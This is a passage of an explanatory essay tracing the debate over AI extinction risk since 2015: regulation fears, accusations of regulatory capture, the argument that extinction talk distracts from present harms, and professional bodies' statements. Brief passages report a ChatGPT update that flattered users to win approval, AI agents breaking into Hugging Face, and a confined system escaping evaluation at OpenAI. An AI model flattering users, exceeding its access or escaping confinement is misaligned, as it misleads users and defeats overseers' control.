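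In 2015 GiveWell considered calls for regulation premature, because people understood neither the risks nor the options well. But it guessed that paying for research would make bad laws less likely. It reasoned that governments might regulate AI anyway and would do it better with some analysis to draw on, and that they would see less need to step in if computer scientists visibly took the risks seriously. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, conceded to the sceptics in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that efforts to publicise the risks had already contributed "to some degree" to inaccurate coverage, which could lead to premature regulation.

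### Money, opinion and law since 2015

Atkinson made the testable prediction that alarm would reduce support for research, development and adoption. ITIF thought alarm could discourage public and private investment.

Warnings about AI grew much louder, and investment soared. Stanford University's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, more than thirteen times the 2014 figure. Investment fell in 2022 and 2023, but investors were retreating from technology in general as interest rates rose. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI two months earlier. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but this was not an AI winter.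 If another winter does come, those of 1974 and 1987 suggest that disappointed investors will cause it.

Americans did become more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center regularly asks them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, when people could both try a capable AI and read Hinton's warnings, so the polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product. Concern has not prevented adoption, however. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*.

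The fear of regulation came closest to being right. In 2015 no country had a law on advanced AI. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that a single paragraph of the act lists cyberattacks and help with making weapons alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. From January 2027 New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

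The warnings contributed to new laws, but it is a stretch to call these laws overregulation. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The US federal government has moved toward less regulation. President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

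The closest thing to the feared backlash is a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other non-profits filed on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The non-profits cited company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, as the Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. If they win, the sceptics of 2015 will have been right that such warnings can lead to a backlash, but that would not show they were right to dismiss the danger.

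LeCun has since described a harm unrelated to funding or regulation. In May 2026 he said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction, and Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quoted him as calling such fears "extremely destructive". That is a good reason to be careful with claims of certain doom, but a weaker reason to withhold an honest estimate. Many young people are also distressed about climate change, and few scientists would stop publishing forecasts for that reason.

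### Who gains from fear

In 2015 the sceptics expected alarm about superintelligence to hurt the AI industry, but by 2023 some of them were accusing the industry's biggest companies of spreading it.

The first serious proposals for control came in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Ng and LeCun held an online discussion to oppose it. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism". He was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research, which could also make the technology safer. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models.

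According to Constantin, Ng told a Senate forum that December that large companies were hyping fear to create rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He repeated the charge in September 2026. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's leading firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

A safety law can protect the leading firms through the fixed costs of compliance, but this depends heavily on whom the law exempts. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue loses 1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million loses half. The large company may be glad to pay if the law removes its future competitors. But if the law exempts every developer with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing until it reaches that size.

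LeCun suspects a simpler motive. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) reported that he told Axios the chief executives of AI companies "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". This explanation doesn't depend on any law being passed, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it.

### California's bill of 2024

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It was an early test of how the companies would treat an actual law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, bring in outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or an attack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

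California's SB 1047 was a safety bill that exempted small developers. Most of the large companies opposed it, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although Altman had asked for licences little more than a year earlier. Anthropic requested amendments, got several of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who by then owned an AI company, supported the bill, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Ng and LeCun opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security.

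Opponents had a serious objection to the bill that the $100 million threshold does not address. Many start-ups build on models that Meta and others give away. If developers had to worry about liability for what strangers did with modified copies, they might stop giving models away, which would hurt start-ups that the law itself did not cover. This objection doesn't support the charge of regulatory capture, though, because Meta, the best-known company giving models away, opposed the bill.

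Industry money has since largely opposed strict regulation too. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. A defender of Ng can answer that companies often praise regulation in general but fight specific laws that would bind them. That may well describe OpenAI, but a company that does this is trying to avoid rules rather than write ones that keep competitors out.

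### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

Critics again accused the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture when the companies asked for limits on themselves. In September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

Ng interpreted the wave of warnings as another publicity campaign. Constantin's own reporting found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating. Within days of Coxon's resignation post, technology workers were parodying it with absurd resignation letters. It would also be odd for Anthropic to arrange the post as publicity two months before selling its shares.

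In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

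Some of the plan fits Sacks's description. Anthropic can easily afford evaluators and risk assessments. A rule that slows every frontier developer also tends to keep the leader ahead, and Anthropic had the strongest public model that month, according to independent tests. Amodei's opposition to a general pause leaves Anthropic free to keep selling its existing models.

The waiting period and the blocking power are harder to explain this way. Both would first affect the companies with the strongest models, and might never affect a start-up far behind them. It is also strange for a company to request a government power to stop training just as it asks investors to value its future models. LeCun's suspicion about advertising explains why an executive might talk about danger, but not why he would ask for a law that could stop the dangerous product from being built.

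Commercial motives also cannot explain where the worry came from. Turing and Good expressed it decades before there was an AI industry to protect, and Bostrom's book appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Executives can still exploit a worry that others hold sincerely, and the executives' own reasons may be mixed.

Etzioni's old objection, that China would take the lead if America slowed down, also applies to Amodei's plan. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes an agreement to slow down easier to imagine than it was in 2017, though it does not commit China to one.

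Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them yet law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to the kind of barrier that Ng fears. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would heavily burden companies with many users. The companies' lobbying on these bills is better evidence of their motives than anything executives say in interviews, because a company that wanted only to keep rivals out would lobby for the approvals and against the liability.

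## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some sceptics worried that a backlash would hurt AI research. Others thought that talk of extinction took attention away from people whom AI was already affecting and who needed it. Two groups with little else in common have made this second argument. Machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng pointed to job losses, while researchers on fairness and power, such as Kate Crawford and Timnit Gebru, pointed to discrimination and to who decides which problems matter.

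### Ng on jobs

Ng often changed the subject to jobs after making his comparison with Mars. In March 2016 he predicted that AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years", as Higginbotham reported, and suggested that governments pay a basic income. He doubted the United States was ready for that, so he proposed paying people to study instead.

A year later he went further. According to Lynch, he told his Stanford audience that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious problem of job displacement, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. "AI software will be in direct competition with a lot of people for jobs," he said.

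Ng's date was too early, since American unemployment fell over the next three years. There is also little sign that anyone was hiding the subject. Bill Gates said in his 2015 warning that he expected machines to take over many jobs before they became dangerous. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also warns about extinction, said that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. An executive who wanted to use extinction to distract people from job losses would be unlikely to talk about both.

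### Crawford, Domingos and Gebru

Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* in June 2016 that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from the discrimination that developers were already building into software. One of her examples was a program that American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had just reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 24% of the white defendants. The program's maker disputed the analysis.

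Crawford also attributed the attention superintelligence got to the loudest voices in the debate. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that these were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator". She wrote that the threats had already arrived for people who faced bias. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers as well as the public.

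Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, had made a similar point in April 2015. He said the trouble with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". But according to the university's computer science department (UW CSE 2015), he and his colleague Dan Weld thought that AI with general intelligence would require safeguards, though it was a long way off.

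The court software is a good example of what Domingos meant. It was a fairly crude scoring system that mattered only because judges relied on it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, later quoted his line in an essay excerpted in *Smart*, and argued that the most dangerous thing about AI systems is that people will trust them too much. She and Domingos both contrasted this with the fear of superintelligence, but the two worries are compatible, because people who hand decisions to stupid machines are unlikely to become more careful with more capable ones.

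Gebru, a computer scientist, had shown that attention to present harms can help get them fixed. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Within about a year of hearing the results, Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 21% to under 2%. If publicity gets problems fixed this quickly, anything that draws it away does damage, which is probably the best reason to take the distraction argument seriously.

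In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major on the harms of large language models. Within days the four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

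Gebru has since made a broader accusation. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build general AI grew out of a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate people's decisions. On this account, the people who fear superintelligence and those building it belong to one movement. History gives this some support, since OpenAI's founders were worried about the danger and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in 2017. But even if fear of dangerous machines led people to build them, that does not show the machines are safe. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly argued in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still kill everyone.

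The two groups wanted different remedies. Ng wanted AI to spread and governments to look after the people it displaced, while Crawford and Gebru wanted to restrain the companies.

### The claim in its exact form

Ng, Crawford and Gebru all claim that focusing on extinction risk takes attention, money and lawmakers' time away from present harms, because these resources are limited.

Suppose donors give an extra $10 million to research on extinction risk, and work on present harms receives $4 million less than it otherwise would have. The displacement is 40%. It would be zero if all the extra money came from, say, malaria prevention, and negative if interest in extinction risk led donors to give more to work on present harms. The distraction argument holds only if the figure is clearly above zero. Displacement can occur even while spending on present harms grows, because that spending might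 double in a period when it would otherwise have tripled.

Even if talk of extinction draws a lot of attention away from present harms, that is not enough to show that people should talk about it less. Whether they should also depends on how large the risk is. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, made this objection to a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price, a philosopher who helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He did not think *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to dismiss the risk so confidently.

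In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) reject multiplying the chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live. They argue that even if the chance is only 1%, nothing that happens to people today can outweigh the result. They also point out that the 1% is an opinion, not a measured frequency, and that adding up benefits leaves no room for rights that nobody may trade away.

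The objection about future generations is fair, but the case for concern does not depend on counting them. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The objection about the 1% is harder to answer, because AI researchers' guesses in surveys vary enormously. But that leaves the size of the risk unknown and does not show that the risk is small.

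In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the popular version of the distraction argument into four claims: extinction talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of existing AI. They found little evidence that extinction talk causes any of these things. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, for example, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. They conceded that some distraction was possible. They were not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

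### The survey experiments of 2024

The most direct test of the claim concerns the public's attention. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

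Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. In the first experiment, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. This question seemed to mix likelihood with importance, so in the second experiment they rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In the third, they answered all three questions.

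If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups' ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally look for a figure below 0.05.

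| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
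| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, so participants evidently took them in. But six of the seven differences for immediate harm are positive, including the only one that is clearly more than chance. Whichever headlines they read, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

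The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and a critic could reasonably ask whether it was real. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The margin of error for the third result, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. But the two experiments differed in that the second included Britons, and each participant in it rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harm instead of all of them.

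*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cited the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through years of coverage. And people rating problems one at a time can rate them all highly, while a newspaper editor has limited space on the front page and must choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier experiments to rank the risks and say whether they would support a petition for responsible AI, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

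Talk of extinction may not draw much public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, whereas concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a reason of their own to talk about present harms.

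### Shared causes and remedies

Another reply is that the two sets of problems are connected. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the policies and research directions people choose now may constrain what anyone can do about more powerful systems later, and that people working on present problems could use the forecasting done by those focused on the long term.

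In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) thought that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused some of the disagreement because they mix up how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Court software that discriminates already exists, but if it keeps people out of work and in prison, it could entrench inequality for generations. A debate with only two sides tends to miss such cases. Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that Oren Etzioni's disagreement with Bostrom over when superintelligence would arrive was really about whether work on superintelligence now was important and likely to succeed.

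Some present harms have the same cause as the risks feared from superintelligence. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because it flattered users and endorsed their worst ideas. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training, and the model had learnt to earn approval. This had consequences for vulnerable people, and it came from the kind of badly chosen objective that Stuart Russell warns about.

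The two camps' remedies also overlap. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, and had proposed some of them in their own paper. Outside audits also serve both camps, since an auditor needs much the same access to a model to test it for discrimination as for deception. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) hoped the two camps would find this sort of common ground.

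But some remedies do not overlap. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on extinction could in theory inform each other. They say this doesn't happen in practice because longtermists consider extinction so much more important that they put it first whenever they have to choose. That objection applies to anyone who reasons this way, but many people who fear extinction don't. It is also about budgets and laws, which surveys of public concern cannot measure.

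### Research money

Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, far more than most groups working on discrimination will ever receive. However, ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy, five months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

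Individual grants did not shrink either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. These figures are good evidence against a collapse in funding, but they don't rule out that the grants would have been even larger if nobody had mentioned extinction.

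Whether extinction funding takes money away from work on present harms depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy chose AI safety from a list of causes that included global health, farm animals and pandemics, so its AI safety grants probably displaced grants for those causes more than they displaced the Ford Foundation's grants. Displacement is more plausible within a single budget. Loi and colleagues complain that extinction takes up a large share of the money for alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend), and that problems such as chatbots manipulating users' emotions lose out. Researchers' time is also limited, because a doctoral student who spends four years on one problem can't spend them on another. Crawford and Calo's 2016 claim was about this limit on researchers' time, and nobody appears to have tested it by examining what researchers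 would otherwise have worked on.

### Laws and officials' time

US policy gives the distraction claim little support. President Biden's order of October 2023, issued when extinction was in the news, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement as well as dangerous models. In September 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what one would expect if the claim were true. In April 2025 Congress passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI, but it has passed nothing comparable on extinction.

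Because a legislature can pass a law on a subject and still neglect it, critics also look at who has access to officials. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who ran the Senate's forums on AI in 2023. The placement was a real channel of influence, but only one of the nine forums was mainly about catastrophic risk. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

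Britain is a better example for the critics. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk concerned misuse or loss of control, and one concerned harms to society such as unfairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias.

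A government body with a limited staff did choose to work on severe risks over discrimination, but talk of extinction may not have been the reason. The government presented the change as a move towards national security, with more work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and it was also trying to attract AI companies at the time. A fair test would compare how regulators divided their staff before and after warnings of extinction, in countries where those warnings were prominent and in countries where they were not.

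Nearly all of this evidence also comes from before September 2026, when warnings of extinction reached a far larger audience than in 2023. Congress now has three major proposals on the most advanced AI before it. The time its committees spend on them will leave less for other subjects, but it is still unknown whether they will spend less time on discrimination in hiring or on a subject unrelated to AI.

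## What professional bodies said

Politicians and journalists who want to know what the field thinks tend to turn to its professional bodies. Between 2015 and 2021, several of these bodies published material that touched on superintelligence, but very little of it was an official position. Most came from office-holders writing in their own names, panels that spoke only for their own members, or individuals who signed a list of principles.

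### Two presidents of the AI association

*Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) responded in January 2015 to the "luminaries" who had spoken of AI as a threat to humanity. Thomas Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a former president. They wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction", though they also thought the field had a lot of work to do on the risks of relying on AI. Readers disagreed about whether this was a dismissal. One member of the forum LessWrong posted an excerpt as an example of experts playing down existential risk. Another called the post inaccurate, and it is now titled *(misleading title removed)*.

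In October the two published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), without the remark about science fiction. They judged the risk of losing control of machines to be "very small and far in the future", but said that computer scientists had to investigate it. They asked for deeper study of how superintelligence, or anything else, might lead to even a temporary loss of control. If the study found a significant risk, researchers would have to develop safety practices.

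Dietterich and Horvitz argued that an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists know about computational complexity. Complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. For some planning problems, the methods known in 2015 needed about twice as much work for each item added. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If designing a better AI is a problem of this kind, each generation of machines needs far more computation than the last to make the same improvement, so the explosion would not last.

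But nobody had shown that designing AI is such a problem. The same limits apply to people, so they give no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that nobody had explored the possibility in depth with formal methods, and that machines designing themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

Dietterich and Horvitz considered five nearer risks more urgent: software bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, the handover of control between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. In the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, a machine takes an order literally, such as a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible that drives at 125 miles an hour. They thought many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this theme.

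They conceded more to Bostrom than their tone suggests, because he and Stuart Russell had the same concern. Their remedy was a machine that infers what people intend and can recognize when to "ask for directions", which is close to Russell's proposal for a robot that is uncertain about what people want. They added that an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were closer to that description than to Bostrom's.

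The magazine ran the article as opinion, and it committed AAAI to nothing.

### Stanford's first report

Horvitz also created the project behind a much-reported reassurance of the following year, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford. He and his wife, Mary, endowed the study, which is to report every five years for a century. AI100 traces its origins to an AAAI panel of 2008–09 on long-term AI futures, whose questions proved too large for a single study. In the founding memo, available as Microsoft's *AI100 framing memo* (2016), Horvitz assigned a standing committee to recruit a new panel of experts for each report. He listed loss of control as a subject to study, and he wanted researchers to address the public's anxieties even if they proved unwarranted.

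Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first panel, whose 17 members included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016, the panel reported "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They added that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future. They also thought superhuman robots were probably impossible.

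The finding that the threat was not "imminent" is hard to dispute, and Bostrom had never said that it was. In an article reposted by gotcha!, Russell agreed with the finding but questioned whether the report was too rosy. In the same article Max Tegmark, the physicist who ran the Future of Life Institute, called the claim about superhuman robots "controversial". He thought the panel might have been too hasty in dismissing the risks from unforeseen changes in technology.

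The panel had not really studied the question. Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that its task was to describe how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The report covers eight areas of life, including transport, health care and entertainment, and loss of control is not one of them. Reporters nevertheless picked out the aside about humankind. Digital Trends told readers in *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* that they could "take a breath", at least for now, and GeekWire contrasted the panel's finding with the warnings from Hawking and Musk. In *100 year study on AI* (2016), Horvitz put the passage on a slide about fears of a "Rise of the Machines".

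The university panel made recommendations about nearer-term issues. It called for more technical expertise in government, and for more money and fewer obstacles for research on AI's fairness, security, privacy and social effects. It also echoed earlier concerns about a backlash, warning that fear and suspicion of AI would get in the way of making AI safe and reliable, according to a GeekWire article published five years later.

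### The White House report

The American government's report of October 2016 was more considered. It came from a subcommittee that the government had set up that May within the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report was official advice, but the administration that issued it had three months left in office.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the subcommittee's argument that the best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks was to address the milder security, privacy and safety risks already visible, while funding research on longer-term capabilities. The subcommittee said it was prudent to give "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but that this should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

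The subcommittee also wanted the government to watch for milestones in AI and tell senior officials about them. Anyone who puts off a problem because it is distant needs a way to notice when it gets closer, and Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars did not include one.

A companion research plan went further. Its section on safety considered machines that might one day rewrite their own software, and called for research on:

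- systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it
- machines that infer what their users value
- values that survive when a machine modifies itself

All four concerns appear in Bostrom's book. In the same month, the government told policymakers not to let superintelligence drive their decisions and told scientists to work on controlling it. The two pieces of advice are consistent, but only the first reassured anyone. Confinement during evaluation failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

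### Companies and signatories

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, with Horvitz as one of its two interim chairs and Yann LeCun on its board. In its eight founding tenets, which nobody could enforce, the companies promised to spread AI's benefits widely, protect privacy, make AI understandable and keep it reliable and within secure limits. The tenets did not mention superintelligence or extinction. The promise of secure limits could cover a machine that escapes human control, but a company did not need to have considered that risk to sign it.

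The Asilomar principles of January 2017 were much more explicit. The Future of Life Institute invited researchers to a conference at Asilomar, in California, and kept only the principles that at least 90% of attendees accepted. Five of the 23 are about the long term. They include avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, preparing for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to "their expected impact", and keeping strict control over systems that improve or copy themselves. The Stanford panel had made a fairly strong assumption about those limits four months earlier, when it called superhuman robots probably impossible.

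More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including LeCun, signed the Asilomar AI Principles. The principles call for efforts to reduce AI risks in proportion to their expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Someone who puts the probability close to zero can therefore sign in good faith and then do almost nothing. The signatures also did not bind any company or professional society. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, in a resolution that created no duties.

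Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* judges that most of the 23 principles conflict with current practice. This is hard to check because many of the principles are vague, but the one on self-improving systems is specific enough. AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, and Dario Amodei's waiting period is still only a proposal.

### The engineering and computing societies

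The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) came closest to putting superintelligence into a professional document. Its programme on the ethics of autonomous systems published drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and December 2017, each with a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The committee responsible for the chapter warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that safety may be hard to add afterwards. It wanted developers to put more effort into safety as capabilities grew, and it adopted Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

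The drafts presented the opinions of committee members, not the IEEE's own position. The committee's chairs were Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, who later argued with LeCun on Facebook. The strongest warning from a professional body in these years therefore came from people who were already worried. The IEEE's fuller edition, published in March 2019, has no such chapter.

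The ACM's official positions from this period left superintelligence out. In January 2017 its American policy council issued seven principles for algorithms that make decisions about people, covering matters such as explanations, redress and audits. The ACM's 2018 code of ethics requires members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. That rule would apply to a dangerously capable machine, although the drafters were probably thinking of more ordinary ones.

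AAAI produced *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) with the Computing Community Consortium, a body that plans research for American computer scientists. Yolanda Gil, then AAAI's president, led the work with Bart Selman, who had played down the risk of an AI takeover in 2015. They asked the government for national research centres, shared data and computing, and a larger workforce. Their research priorities were to combine separate AI abilities, improve how machines interact with people, and build learning systems that can detect their own limits. The third would help with safety of any kind, but superintelligence was not a priority. The roadmap refers readers to Stanford's first report for the state of the art.

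### Stanford's second report

In September 2021 a new Stanford panel chaired by Michael Littman published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. Littman was one of the four researchers Ramez Naam had quoted against the warnings in 2015. He said that AI had moved out of research labs and become "something that's out in society affecting people's lives", according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which hosts the project.

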